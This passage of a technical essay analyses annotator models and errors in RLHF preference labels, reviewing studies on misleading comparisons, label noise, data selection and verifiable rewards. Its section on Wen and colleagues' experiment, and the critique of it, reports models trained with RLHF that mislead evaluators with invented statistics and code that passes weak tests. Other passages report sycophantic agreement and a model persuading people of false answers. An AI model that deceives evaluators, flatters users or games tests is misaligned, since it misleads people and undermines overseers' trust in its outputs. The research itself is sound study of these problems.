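An obvious repair is to allow negative ease. An ease of −1.39 would give an annotator with an ability of 1 an accuracy of 20%, which describes a misleading comparison well. But the votes are equally probable if solution A is correct and the ease is −1.39 or if solution B is correct and the ease is +1.39, so the choice between these explanations depends on the prior. If the developer assumes that 1% of comparisons have negative ease, and that the sizes of the ease values follow the same distribution on both sides of zero, the model's confidence in a unanimous vote cannot exceed 99%, however many annotators vote. A 1% chance of error is more realistic than 1 in 800,000, but the developer has to get the 1% from a source other than the votes.

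*The Multidimensional Wisdom of Crowds* (Welinder, Branson and colleagues, 2010) presents a model in which each image has a signal that every annotator sees with some added noise. In the simplest version, the signal is a single number, centred on +1 for images in the positive class and −1 for those in the negative class, with a standard deviation of 0.8 for both. About 11% of images then have a signal on the wrong side of zero, and every unbiased annotator does worse than chance on them. The 11% is not a measurement, because it follows from settings the researchers chose somewhat arbitrarily. Even if unlimited labels established that an image's signal was −0.5, the model would still give a 17% chance that the image belonged to the positive class. On 200 photographs of two similar kinds of bird, each labelled by 40 annotators, the model recovered the correct labels better than GLAD, Dawid–Skene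 and majority vote.

In this model, more skilled annotators are wrong more often on a misleading item. If the signal is −0.5 and the correct class is positive, an annotator whose noise has a standard deviation of 2 is right 40% of the time, while one with a standard deviation of 0.5 is right only 16% of the time. The Rasch form, σ(α − b), also allows accuracy below 50%, but its accuracy rises with skill, and an annotator whose ability exceeds the item's difficulty is usually right. The Rasch form seems closer to the average-speed problem, because people who know more about averages are more likely to reject solution B. Under this form, a developer could learn something from who voted for which solution, if some annotators were able enough to see the error.

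How far accuracy can fall also depends on the kind of task. *Crowdsourcing Control* (2012) models questions with open answers, where accuracy approaches zero as difficulty rises because a person who can't work out the answer is unlikely to guess it. A separate parameter models the tendency of people who are wrong to give the same wrong answer. A comparison has only two options, so everyone who is wrong gives the same wrong answer.

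Gold items supply the missing information, but GLAD has no suitable parameter for it. Suppose the developer tells the model that solution A is correct, and that all five annotators, still with an ability of 1, chose solution B. The best-fitting ease under the standard prior is then about 0.52, which gives each annotator a 63% chance of being right. Under the model, the five errors are bad luck on a hard item, with a probability of less than 1%. If the model can also adjust the abilities, it lowers all five, even though the item caused the errors. Kamar and colleagues used expert labels differently. Their models link the known errors to measurable features of the task, so they can learn in which direction a certain kind of item biases people and apply this to items without expert labels.

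### Evaluators against a trained model

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment on whether RLHF produces outputs of this kind, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained language models on two tasks with known answers and asked people to judge outputs from before and after training.

In the first task, a model read a question about a long passage, chose one of two answers and argued for it. The researchers hired 35 freelancers through Upwork, most of whom described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. They had three minutes to decide which answer was correct, and could see both the passage and the model's argument. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words. Reading one that long would take about 20 minutes at the speeds de Langis and colleagues recorded.

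In the second task, models wrote programs for difficult coding problems. Ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes per program to decide whether it was correct, and could write tests and run the code. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

For question answering, one version of the reward model was trained on people's judgements of answers and arguments about such passages. The other was trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two models' answers. For programs, the reward was passing the two simplest available tests, which imitated how the students checked code. The researchers drew 250 questions from each dataset.

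| Task and reward | Error rate before | Error rate after | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. After training, the share of outputs that people approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the share that were correct barely changed.

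Evaluators used the full three minutes on questions both before and after the model's training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540 before training), so laziness doesn't explain the errors. A few gullible people don't explain them either, since between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, did worse on the trained model's outputs.

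The trained models' mistakes were also harder to see. The original model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, while the trained one argued consistently for one answer and invented statistics to support it. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed all of the three to five tests that a student wrote. In one example, the evaluator accepted the trained model's program, which passed 27% of the full set of tests, but not the original model's, which passed 58%. On the passages, evaluators also became more likely to accept a wrong answer with 100% confidence, so a developer could not have found these errors by looking for hesitant judgements.

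Only the first setting has an overall error rate above 50%, at 58.5%. If about half of the model's answers were wrong, accepted wrong answers account for about 33 of those 58.5 points. The other 26 come from correct answers that evaluators rejected, perhaps because the model argued badly even when it was right. The rate at which people accepted wrong outputs measures deception more directly. It rose above 50% in both question-answering settings but stayed just below 50% for programs.

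### What the critique changes

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code behind these results and found serious problems in the training. The code cut the passages to a few hundred tokens before giving them to the model. GPT-4o compared the cut and uncut versions and classified between 86% and 88% of the questions as no longer answerable from the cut text. The reward model received only the question, the two answers and the argument, without the passage. A model that lacks the text it needs can't learn to answer correctly, and a reward model that can't check the facts can reward an argument only for how it sounds. When Chandna and colleagues reproduced the original training, their model chose the same letter in about 98% of its answers.

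They then repaired the version with the general reward. They gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and let the model reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%. In a further run, they kept the other changes but shortened the passages again for the language model and withheld them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to guessing, so the full passage explains most of the gain. But the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell, so changing the model or the prompting was enough to remove that pattern.

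Wen and colleagues replied to the critics that they had limited the information by design, because human supervisors often lack the time to check a long source. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper never mentions this and presents the setup as standard practice. The objection seems right. Even a busy supervisor can look up a quotation in the source, but this reward model was not given the source.

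The critique covers less of the programming task. About 30% of the problem descriptions exceeded the length limit and were cut off, and programs were limited to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense code that the students found hard to read. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the programming model or the question-answering model that scored 58.5%, which was trained with the task-specific reward. Its reward model also lacked the passage, so the same doubt applies.

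So the experiment is no longer good evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. The critics accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in products trained on user feedback. But they question how strongly the incentive acts in standard training on annotators' labels.

They did not repeat the human study, and their findings give no reason to discard it. The evaluators in that study accepted 65% to 70% of the trained models' wrong answers within three minutes, even though they had the passage that the models lacked. That result is about how people judge a certain kind of text, so it holds however the text was produced. It is limited, though, because the evaluators judged one argument at a time, whereas an RLHF annotator sees two answers and might notice that they contradict each other.

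### Majority votes below 50%

A majority vote lowers accuracy when annotators are right less than half the time, and by a theorem that Condorcet published in 1785, the loss grows with the size of the group. An error rate of 58.5% means an accuracy of 41.5%. If annotators had that accuracy on every comparison and judged independently, a majority vote would do this:

| Annotators | Majority is right |
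|---|---|
| 1 | 41.5% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 34% |
| 11 | 28% |
| 21 | 21% |
| 101 | 4% |

A developer who paid for five labels instead of one would get more wrong labels and be more confident in them. GLAD would not help, because it would fit the same votes by estimating that annotators are right 58.5% of the time.

The calculation depends on accuracy being the same on every comparison, but the 41.5% is an average over many questions. Suppose that annotators are right 75% of the time on half of the comparisons and 8% of the time on the other half, which also averages 41.5%. A majority of five would then be right 45% of the time, slightly more often than one annotator, because the vote improves accuracy on the first half by more than it reduces it on the second. With very large groups, the figure would approach 50%. Adding annotators makes the majority less accurate on comparisons where most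 people are wrong, and the average doesn't show how many of those there are.

### Convincing falsehoods in recent experiments

Some questions mislead people even without a persuasive answer. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and tested them on 90 students. Average accuracy was 47%, ranging from 88% on a question about a lottery to 19% on one about a canoe. If all the students had an ability of 1, GLAD would treat the wrong answer to the canoe question as correct and give the question an ease of 1.45. The lottery question would get 1.99, and a question that split the students evenly would get zero. GLAD would therefore rate the most misleading of the 30 questions as one of the easier ones. The researchers chose the questions to be hard,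 so the set can't show how common such questions are.

Students then discussed some of the questions with GPT-4.5, which had instructions to argue for an assigned answer whether or not it was true. In the first experiment, students learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the final question, where the model always argued against the student's own answer, it persuaded them in 82% of cases when it argued for the false answer and 76% when it argued for the true one, a difference that chance could easily explain. The students had felt least sure about these questions, which made them easier to sway.

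When people got no feedback, an assistant that had always been wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that had always been right. RLHF annotators usually aren't told afterwards whether a solution was correct either. Across the four experiments, the truth had an advantage only when people had been very confident of their answer beforehand.

Other studies also found that a good argument for a wrong answer can mislead people, though it doesn't always push their accuracy below one half. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), people who argued for wrong quiz answers lowered the quiz takers' accuracy by 7.8 points to 62.4%, and the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more persuasive than they were. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that people judged more of a model's answers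 to be correct, including wrong ones, when they could also read its reasoning or an explanation written afterwards. That study had only 25 people in each condition, but it is relevant to solution B, which owes much of its appeal to the explanation under each heading.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports the most extreme figures. When a model answered without giving an explanation or sources, participants agreed with it 67.2% of the time if it was right and 78.2% of the time if it was wrong, so their accuracy on the questions it got wrong was only 21.8%. They also felt more confident on those questions and spent less time on them, which is the opposite of what a developer would expect if confidence and speed indicated an easy item. But the researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study answered correctly, and they warn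 that the result probably reflects this choice.

None of these experiments uses real preference data. Research that does has mostly looked at sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users. Early work by Sharma and colleagues, described in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, asked whether people prefer agreement even when the user is wrong. In three datasets of human choices, they had a language model grade how far each answer validated the user's claim and whether the claim was valid. The margin below is the share of comparisons in which the chosen answer was the more validating one, minus the share in which it was the less validating one.

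| Comparisons | Anthropic's HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All with a claim by the user | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The preference for agreement is weak overall, and much of it occurs where agreement is appropriate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data do not support a simple story in which annotators teach models to flatter. The exception is Chatbot Arena's margin of 23.4 points on invalid moral claims, which implies that voters chose the more validating answer in at least 62% of the pairs that differed in this respect. If validating an invalid claim makes an answer worse, most voters got those comparisons wrong. But the answers also differed in other ways, and the more validating one may sometimes have been better overall. The contrast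 with Community Alignment, which was designed to capture diverse values and has annotators from five countries, suggests that much depends on who the annotators are and what they are asked to do.

Ratings of whole conversations point the same way as the Chatbot Arena figure, but less directly. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one model several sets of instructions. Under pressure from a user, the version told to put accuracy before agreement kept to the truth in 82% of cases, compared with 60% for the model without special instructions. Participants rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying. However, they had discussed policy or received feedback on emails, while the accuracy figures came from a separate benchmark, so nobody chose a false answer over a true one. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*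 (2025) found that people rated sycophantic advice about 9% higher in quality, but advice on personal matters often has no correct answer.

On at least one set of ordinary factual comparisons, people did considerably better than chance. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), eight annotators compared pairs of conversations that ended in different answers to the same question, with the source material in front of them. They called 39 of the 96 pairs equally good. In 41 of the other 57 (72%), they preferred the conversation that an automatic measure of correctness also scored higher. If 72% were their accuracy on every such pair, a majority of five would be right about 86% of the time. Collecting five votes would therefore correct most errors on these pairs but confirm the error in solution B, and a developer can't tell from the votes alone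 which kind of comparison they come from.

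## Which comparisons RLHF needs most

The third premise is that RLHF most needs accurate labels on comparisons that involve subtle errors. This could mean that labels on these comparisons give a reward model the most information, that training on them improves the finished model the most, or that mistakes on them do the most harm. A comparison can rank high on one of these measures and low on another.

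### Information per label

*Fisher information* measures how much one observation helps to estimate an unknown quantity. It is higher when the probability of the observation depends more sharply on that quantity. Information from independent labels adds up, and the standard error of a good estimate is about 1 divided by the square root of the total.

The unknown quantity here is the reward gap Δ. Suppose, as in Sun and colleagues' version of Bradley–Terry, that annotators choose the better answer with probability p = σ(aΔ), where a is their sensitivity to the gap. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) treats this multiplier as an annotator's commitment. But sensitivity also depends on the comparison, because even a committed annotator responds weakly to a difference they can hardly see.

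If the gap widens slightly, the log-probability of a label for the better answer rises at the rate a(1 − p), and the log-probability of a label for the worse answer falls at the rate ap. Fisher information is the average of the squared rates:

information per label = p × a²(1 − p)² + (1 − p) × a²p² = a²p(1 − p)

| Reward gap | Accuracy (a = 1) | Information (a = 1) | Accuracy (a = 0.2) | Information (a = 0.2) |
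|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 50% | 0.010 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 55% | 0.010 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 65% | 0.009 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.007 | 73% | 0.008 |

Plain Bradley–Terry sets a to 1 for every pair, so labels on the closest pairs give the most information about the gap between their two answers. When nearly everyone chooses the same answer, a developer learns that the gap is wide but not how wide.

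Each label provides much less information when the difference is hard to see. If sensitivity, a, falls from 1 to 0.2, the information per label near a tie falls from 0.25 to 0.01, because the formula squares a. With 100 labels, the standard error of the estimated gap rises from 0.2 to 1, and getting it back to 0.2 would take 2,500 labels.

Even these figures are optimistic, since they apply only if the developer knows the sensitivity. A developer who assumes a sensitivity of 1 when it is really 0.2 will estimate a gap of 3 as 0.6, and more labels will make that estimate more precise without correcting it.

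The premise is therefore false for ordinary annotators if it is read as a claim about information. A reliable verdict on solutions A and B might teach a reward model something new, but one hurried annotator's label adds very little information.

### How many labels settle a comparison

A developer may only want to know which answer is better. If annotators are independent and each is right with probability p, the number of labels that makes a majority vote 95% reliable is roughly

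n ≈ 2.71 × p(1 − p) / (p − 0.5)²

| Accuracy | Example | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | a gap of 3 that is easy to see | 1 |
| 73% | a gap of 1 that is easy to see | about 10 |
| 65% | an expert of ability 3 on an item with an ease of 0.2 | about 30 |
| 55% | an ordinary annotator on the same item | about 270 |
| 27% | a misleading comparison | no number is enough |

*Skywork-Reward-V2* estimates that each label costs 10 to 70 cents, so 270 labels for one comparison would cost $27 to $189. A dataset of 10,000 such comparisons would need 2.7 million labels. Using better annotators is cheaper than collecting more labels, even under GLAD's pessimistic assumption that difficulty shrinks an expert's advantage. A mathematician who spots the false step 95% of the time could settle the average-speed comparison alone.

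Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, calculated how many labels are needed to estimate, to within 10 percentage points and with 95% confidence, the share of annotators who prefer an answer. The estimate requires 35 labels if the true share is 90% and 97 if annotators are evenly split. They call this workload unacceptable and look for a way to choose better data instead.

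At 55% annotator accuracy, the 270 labels might be worth buying to detect a hidden difference in quality between two responses, but they would be wasted on a near tie.

### Choosing which pairs to label

Several research groups choose which comparisons to send to annotators by how much information each would provide. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) treats a reward model's score as a weighted sum of features that a neural network computes from the answer. The aim is to estimate the weights, which are used to score every answer. A comparison's information about the weights is the product of two terms. One grows with the difference between the two answers' features. The other is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that one answer is preferred to the other, and it is highest when the outcome is most uncertain. The paper illustrates the second term with chess, where a game between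 a world champion and a beginner reveals little about either player.

Because of the first term, the closest pairs are no longer the best to label. In the simplest case, with a single feature, the information about its weight is proportional to Δ²p(1 − p). This is zero at an exact tie and peaks at a gap of about 2.4, where annotators are right 92% of the time. Two nearly identical answers reveal little about any weight, even when the outcome is uncertain. Shen and colleagues therefore recommend pairs with moderate reward differences and varied features. They compared eight selection rules on two datasets and three language models, and two rules from classical experimental design performed best. Pairing answers from different prompts made labelling even more efficient.

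Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, tested a simpler rule in simulation. They gave 100 items hidden true values and ran a tournament that chose pairs by p(1 − p). The tournament used fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, while a Bradley–Terry model fitted to random pairs needed more than 17,500 to estimate the values better than the tournament did. But the outcome of each simulated comparison depended only on the difference in value, so pairs with the same difference were equally easy to judge.

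A more careful rule ranks comparisons by how much a label would reduce uncertainty about the reward model's parameters. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) describes this rule for control tasks. The rule favours comparisons on which many plausible versions of the reward model make different predictions. If every version predicts an even split, the rule gives a further label no value, although p(1 − p) would rank that comparison first. The rule therefore selects fewer near ties and contested comparisons that the model already predicts correctly.

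It would still overlook many subtle errors. Suppose that earlier labels have trained every plausible version to prefer answers with headings. All of them confidently predict that annotators will choose solution B, so the rule gives the average-speed comparison low priority. The simpler rules also take p from the current reward model, so they too can direct annotators to comparisons it is unsure about but miss those it gets confidently wrong.

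### Training without the difficult comparisons

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* that removing difficult comparisons improved models trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the reward model. If RLHF needed those comparisons most, removing them should have made the models worse. To measure difficulty, they trained models on one half of a dataset and computed the loss on each comparison in the other half. They repeated this with new splits until every comparison had three losses, then averaged them. A high loss means that models trained on similar data predict the recorded label weakly or predict the opposite label.

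They then trained only on the easiest half of UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset. On AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 chat prompts, the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 12.5% to 28.9% for a Mistral model and from 15.5% to 25.3% for a Llama model. The paper's summary gives these gains as "9–16%", meaning percentage points. The method tends to produce longer answers, which the benchmark's automatic judge favours. After a correction for length, the gains were 12.0 and 6.7 points.

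Larger models could use more of the difficult data. On a smaller dataset, the best share of the data to train on was 64% for a model with 3 billion parameters and 81% for one with 14 billion. Gao and colleagues conclude that the hardest comparisons exceed a model's capacity and are not necessarily mislabelled. In support of this, they found that performance still dropped when training reached the hardest 40% of comparisons, even after they flipped those labels.

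The flipping test rules out only that most of the hardest labels were wrong, and a large minority still could have been. Flipping every label in a group reduces the number of wrong labels only if more than half were wrong. If 30% were wrong, flipping them all would raise that to 70%. In another test, Gao and colleagues flipped only the labels that a separate reward model classified as wrong. That raised win rates by less than one point, but this method can correct only the errors that the separate model detects.

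More importantly, their "difficulty" measures how hard a comparison is for the model, not for an annotator. Language models produced the ratings in UltraFeedback, so no human annotator found these comparisons hard or easy. The two kinds of difficulty can conflict. If most labels in a dataset favour the better-presented answer, a wrong label for solution B fits the pattern, has a low loss and stays in the easiest half, while the filter removes a careful annotator's label for solution A because its loss is high.

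Training on only the easier comparisons also lowered maths scores, which chat win rates don't measure. On GSM8K, a test of grade-school maths problems much like the average-speed one, the Mistral model scored 30.4% after ordinary DPO and 14.5% after training on the easiest half. Gao and colleagues attribute the drop to the removal of difficult comparisons, many of which were about maths, and to the model often giving correct answers in a conversational format that the test doesn't accept. Training on the easiest 60% brought the score back to 28.6%. The other three models lost less, between about 1 and 6 points.

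### Disagreement about difficult pairs

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, reply that developers should train on difficult pairs differently rather than drop them. They define a difficult pair as one whose two answers received similar ratings from a language model. They agree that such pairs harm DPO, and argue that this is because pushing two similar answers apart can make the model less likely to produce either. So they applied DPO to the easier pairs, then trained the model to imitate the chosen answer in the 7,387 pairs with the closest ratings. For a Llama model, this raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 9.4% to 14.4%. On another benchmark, Arena-Hard, however, the method scored 16.6%, below ordinary DPO's 20.4%.

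Imitating the chosen answer is sensible when the two answers are almost equally good, since either is worth copying. But when one answer is wrong and the error is hard to see, imitation teaches the model to write the wrong solution whenever the annotator chose it.

Pang and colleagues also reran Gao and colleagues' method. It nearly doubled the uncorrected win rate of the same Llama model, but the length-corrected rate fell slightly below that of ordinary DPO. On a version of Llama already tuned to follow instructions, it scored 3.3%, compared with 19.5% for DPO. The gains from dropping difficult data evidently depend on the model and the training settings.

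Some researchers recommend keeping the difficult pairs and dropping the easy ones. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) selects pairs in which a DPO-trained model gives the two responses nearly equal implicit rewards. On four preference datasets, reward models trained on this selection often matched models trained on all the data.

Lin, Lu and colleagues argue for the reverse, using data that are more relevant because people labelled them. They trained a first reward model on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, used it to score both answers in each comparison, and kept the comparisons with the largest score differences. They report better results after RLHF, as judged by GPT-4.

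To check what the score difference measures, they had GPT-4 relabel 512 comparisons 12 times each. Among the fifth of comparisons with the largest differences, GPT-4 gave the same answer all 12 times in more than half, and 83% of those answers matched the human label. Among the fifth with the smallest differences, GPT-4 gave the same answer every time in fewer than 40%, so a small score difference does predict less consistent labels, at least from GPT-4.

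Their mathematical argument is less convincing. The training loss treats a single label as if everyone had made that choice, even when the true split is 55 to 45, and they show that this error is smallest when preferences are strong. But their derivation assumes that every label favors the more popular answer. In a 55–45 comparison, 45% of labels favor the other answer. Across many comparisons, the labels average out to the correct loss, so weak preferences make training noisier but do not bias it.

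None of these studies isolates comparisons in which people overlook an error. Together, they show that developers can often drop comparisons that are difficult for a model without losing chat quality, which is evidence against the premise that RLHF benefits most, on average, from difficult comparisons. The maths scores suggest that there are exceptions.

### Label noise in different kinds of task

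Wrong labels may do more damage in some tasks than in others. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that noise in preference data typically depends on the item, with more disagreement on complex or ambiguous prompts. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed figures by task in *Beyond Binary Preferences*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on HelpSteer2, replaced a growing share of the human labels with random ones, and tested the result on two benchmarks where guessing scores about 50%.

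| Test | Original labels | Half random | All random |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench: chat | 94.1% | 89.4% | 54.2% |
| RewardBench: safety | 89.7% | 87.8% | 48.0% |
| RewardBench: reasoning | 80.4% | 61.9% | 66.8% |
| RM-Bench: maths | 55.8% | 55.7% | 48.5% |
| RM-Bench: code | 51.5% | 50.0% | 49.8% |

With half the labels random, accuracy falls by 18.5 points on reasoning and by only 2 points on safety. Afsharrad and colleagues infer that preferences about safety leave a clearer signal in the data and that reasoning may benefit more from clean labels. The reasoning scores are erratic, however, which weakens the support this gives the premise. They rise to 72.4% when three quarters of the labels are random and are still 66.8% when all of them are, although random labels contain no information. Something other than the labels evidently affects these scores. It may be answer length, since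 Wu (2026) found in *Aligning to Illusions* that reward models trained on pure noise tend to rank answers by length.

The difference between the first and last columns is more useful because it shows how much the human labels contributed. They added about 40 points on chat and on safety, but only 7 on RM-Bench's maths and 2 on its code. Even with all the original labels, the reward model could barely tell good code from bad. The annotators' labels on such answers may have been unreliable, or a reward model of this size may not have been able to learn from them.

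RM-Bench also includes comparisons like the average-speed one, where the better answer has plainer formatting than the worse one. The reward model trained on the original labels chose the better answer in only 42% of these comparisons, compared with 86% when the better answer had the more elaborate formatting. Such a reward model would probably score solution B above solution A.

The highest rates of apparent error come from robotics. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) compared human labels with the programmed reward in two datasets of a simulated robot hand handling a pen. The labels contradicted the reward in 60% of comparisons in one dataset and 55% in the other. Some of these disagreements may not be errors, because people may have been judging something the programmed reward leaves out, such as smooth movement. But for a developer who needs that particular reward,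 the labels were less accurate than random guessing.

### Errors that do not average out

Training can tolerate many wrong labels if they are random. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons labeled by a much larger reward model instead of annotators. They used each trained model to pick the best of many answers and measured the gain in true quality. The gain grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each tenfold increase in data adds less than the one before. The same pattern held, with a slightly looser fit, after they added Bradley–Terry noise that reversed 33.6% of the labels. Such noise falls mostly on near ties and is independent across labels.

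Consistent errors do more damage than random ones. Wu trained reward models on HH-RLHF with 30% of the labels reversed. The reward model kept most of its ability to separate good answers from bad when the reversed comparisons were those with the widest margins, but lost nearly all of that ability when they were the closest ones. For the smaller of two reward models, reversing the closest 30% changed 40% of its preferences, almost as many as reversing half of all labels at random.

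Wu takes this as evidence that errors on ambiguous pairs are especially harmful. But the original labels on the closest pairs must have contained real information, because reversing coin flips would have produced more coin flips and done no harm. The experiment made that information point the wrong way. Annotators have the same effect when they all fall for the same presentation, but not when they guess on a near tie, so the result is more relevant to misleading comparisons than to difficult ones in general.

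Developers could easily miss the damage. In the same study, reversing 10% of labels at random lowered the reward model's accuracy on test comparisons by only 0.9 points. When half the labels were reversed, picking the highest-scoring of up to 64 answers was no better than picking one at random, yet the reward model's scores for the chosen answers kept rising with the number of candidates.

Selection of this kind also makes rare errors common. Suppose that 2% of a model's answers to a certain kind of problem are polished but wrong, and that the reward model scores those above all others. A set of 64 answers contains at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.98⁶⁴ ≈ 0.73, so picking the highest-scoring answer returns a polished wrong one 73% of the time. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect because it makes high-scoring answers more likely. A type of error can therefore be too rare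 to affect a reward model's average accuracy much and still dominate the trained model's output.

This is the best argument for the third premise. Mistakes on near ties partly cancel out, and the rest do little harm. But when annotators share a mistake about two answers that differ widely in quality, the reward model learns to give high scores to bad answers, and further training makes the language model produce more of them.

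### Where a program can check the answer

For some tasks, developers can avoid the problem by having a program give the reward. This is *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, and it takes different forms in different fields:

- **Reference answers.** A program extracts the final answer from a solution and compares it with a stored one. The check covers only the result, so a solution that reaches the right number by two mistakes that cancel would pass.
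- **Tests.** A program runs the model's code on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. This catches a fault only if some test triggers it, and a model can learn to satisfy weak tests, as Wen and colleagues' programming model did.
- **Machine-checked proofs.** The model writes its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. However well hidden a false step is, the proof fails. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended.

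Headings and a confident tone don't affect any of these checks. The checks also make better use of experts' time. A mathematician who gives a preference label judges only one pair of solutions, but once the mathematician has confirmed that the answer is 40 km/h, a program can mark any number of solutions to that problem.

But the reference answers have to be right. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found measurable losses when 20% to 30% of the training data were wrong, and no safe level of noise. At 50% noise, even improved algorithms did 3.1% to 7.3% worse than the standard algorithm did with clean data. Noise also shortened the models' reasoning. On a set of competition problems, it averaged 1,343 tokens (word fragments) after training on clean data and 932 when all of the data were wrong. Automatic checking therefore still depends on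 accurate human work, but in preparing the reference answers and tests rather than in judging answers.

### What still depends on human judgement

Annotators remain necessary where no such check exists. This includes most writing and advice, summaries of long documents, research reports, explanations, and parts of maths and code, such as whether a proof is clear or a program does what its user wanted. Afsharrad and colleagues' figures are consistent with this, since human labels contributed most on chat and safety, where developers have few automatic checks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls preference data both the strength and the weakness of RLHF, and warns that a labeler may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong.

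The harm from a wrong label in these tasks depends partly on whether faulty answers are caught before anyone relies on them. In the earlier example with a reward gap of 3 and an error rate of 45%, the expected loss was 1.35. If later tests catch nine out of ten faulty answers, the loss falls to about 0.14. If nobody checks the answer, the loss stays at 1.35. The gap would be far wider than 3 for a wrong dose of medicine.

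The third premise therefore holds only for comparisons with a subtle error that would do real harm, that annotators are likely to miss, and that no program or later reader would catch. The average-speed problem doesn't qualify, because a program can compare the final answer with 40 km/h. But the same mistake could occur in a report that averages the death rates of two hospitals without allowing for their different numbers of patients. Such a report may have no reference answer, and an annotator who misses the mistake may be the last person to check the report.

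## Applying annotator models to preference data

No published study appears to fit GLAD to preference labels. Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026) ran the closest recent test of the model in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, using six crowd-labelled datasets with known answers. They fitted item response models with and without the correct labels, and compared the results with GLAD and other baselines. On most datasets, the item response models' ability and difficulty estimates correlated highly between the two fits.

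The good match is encouraging for learning difficulty from votes alone, but it may not extend to comparisons that most annotators get wrong. Labels alone can't show whether most annotators are right, so the algorithm starts from the majority vote.

The methods researchers have applied to preference data are simpler than GLAD. Most describe each annotator by one number or one table and have no parameter for the difficulty of the comparison.

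### Dawid–Skene on preference votes

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, run the Dawid–Skene model on preference data before training. Their method, RGPO, has five steps:

1. It converts each annotator's vote on a comparison into a choice of A, a choice of B or a tie.
2. The EM algorithm estimates a three-by-three confusion matrix for each annotator, together with the probability that the true label of each comparison is A, B or a tie.
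3. The annotator's reliability score is the average of the three rates at which they report a true A, a true B and a true tie correctly.
4. The method drops every comparison whose most probable true label is a tie.
5. The remaining comparisons train the language model, with more weight on those where reliable annotators agree.

To set the weight, the method ignores tie votes and computes each answer's share of the remaining votes, counting reliable annotators more. It then takes the entropy H of these shares, which is 0 for a unanimous vote and 1 for an even one. With the scaling coefficient at 1, the weight is ½(tanh(1 − H) + 1). For five equally reliable annotators, the weight is 0.88 for a five-to-none vote, 0.64 for four to one and 0.51 for three to two. A closely split comparison therefore has more than half the influence of a unanimous one.

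Huang and colleagues tested RGPO on MultiPref and HelpSteer2. For a Llama model trained on MultiPref with DPO, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 35.6% to 38.3%, and the Arena-Hard score rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. The gains were larger with SimPO, a variant of DPO. With SimPO, a Qwen model's length-corrected win rate rose from 73.1% to 80.1%, though a few other scores fell slightly.

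Most of the improvement came from the inferred labels. When the researchers kept the weights but took the labels from ordinary voting, the Llama model's length-corrected rate was 35.8%, almost the same as with plain DPO. The rate was 37.5% with the inferred labels and no weights.

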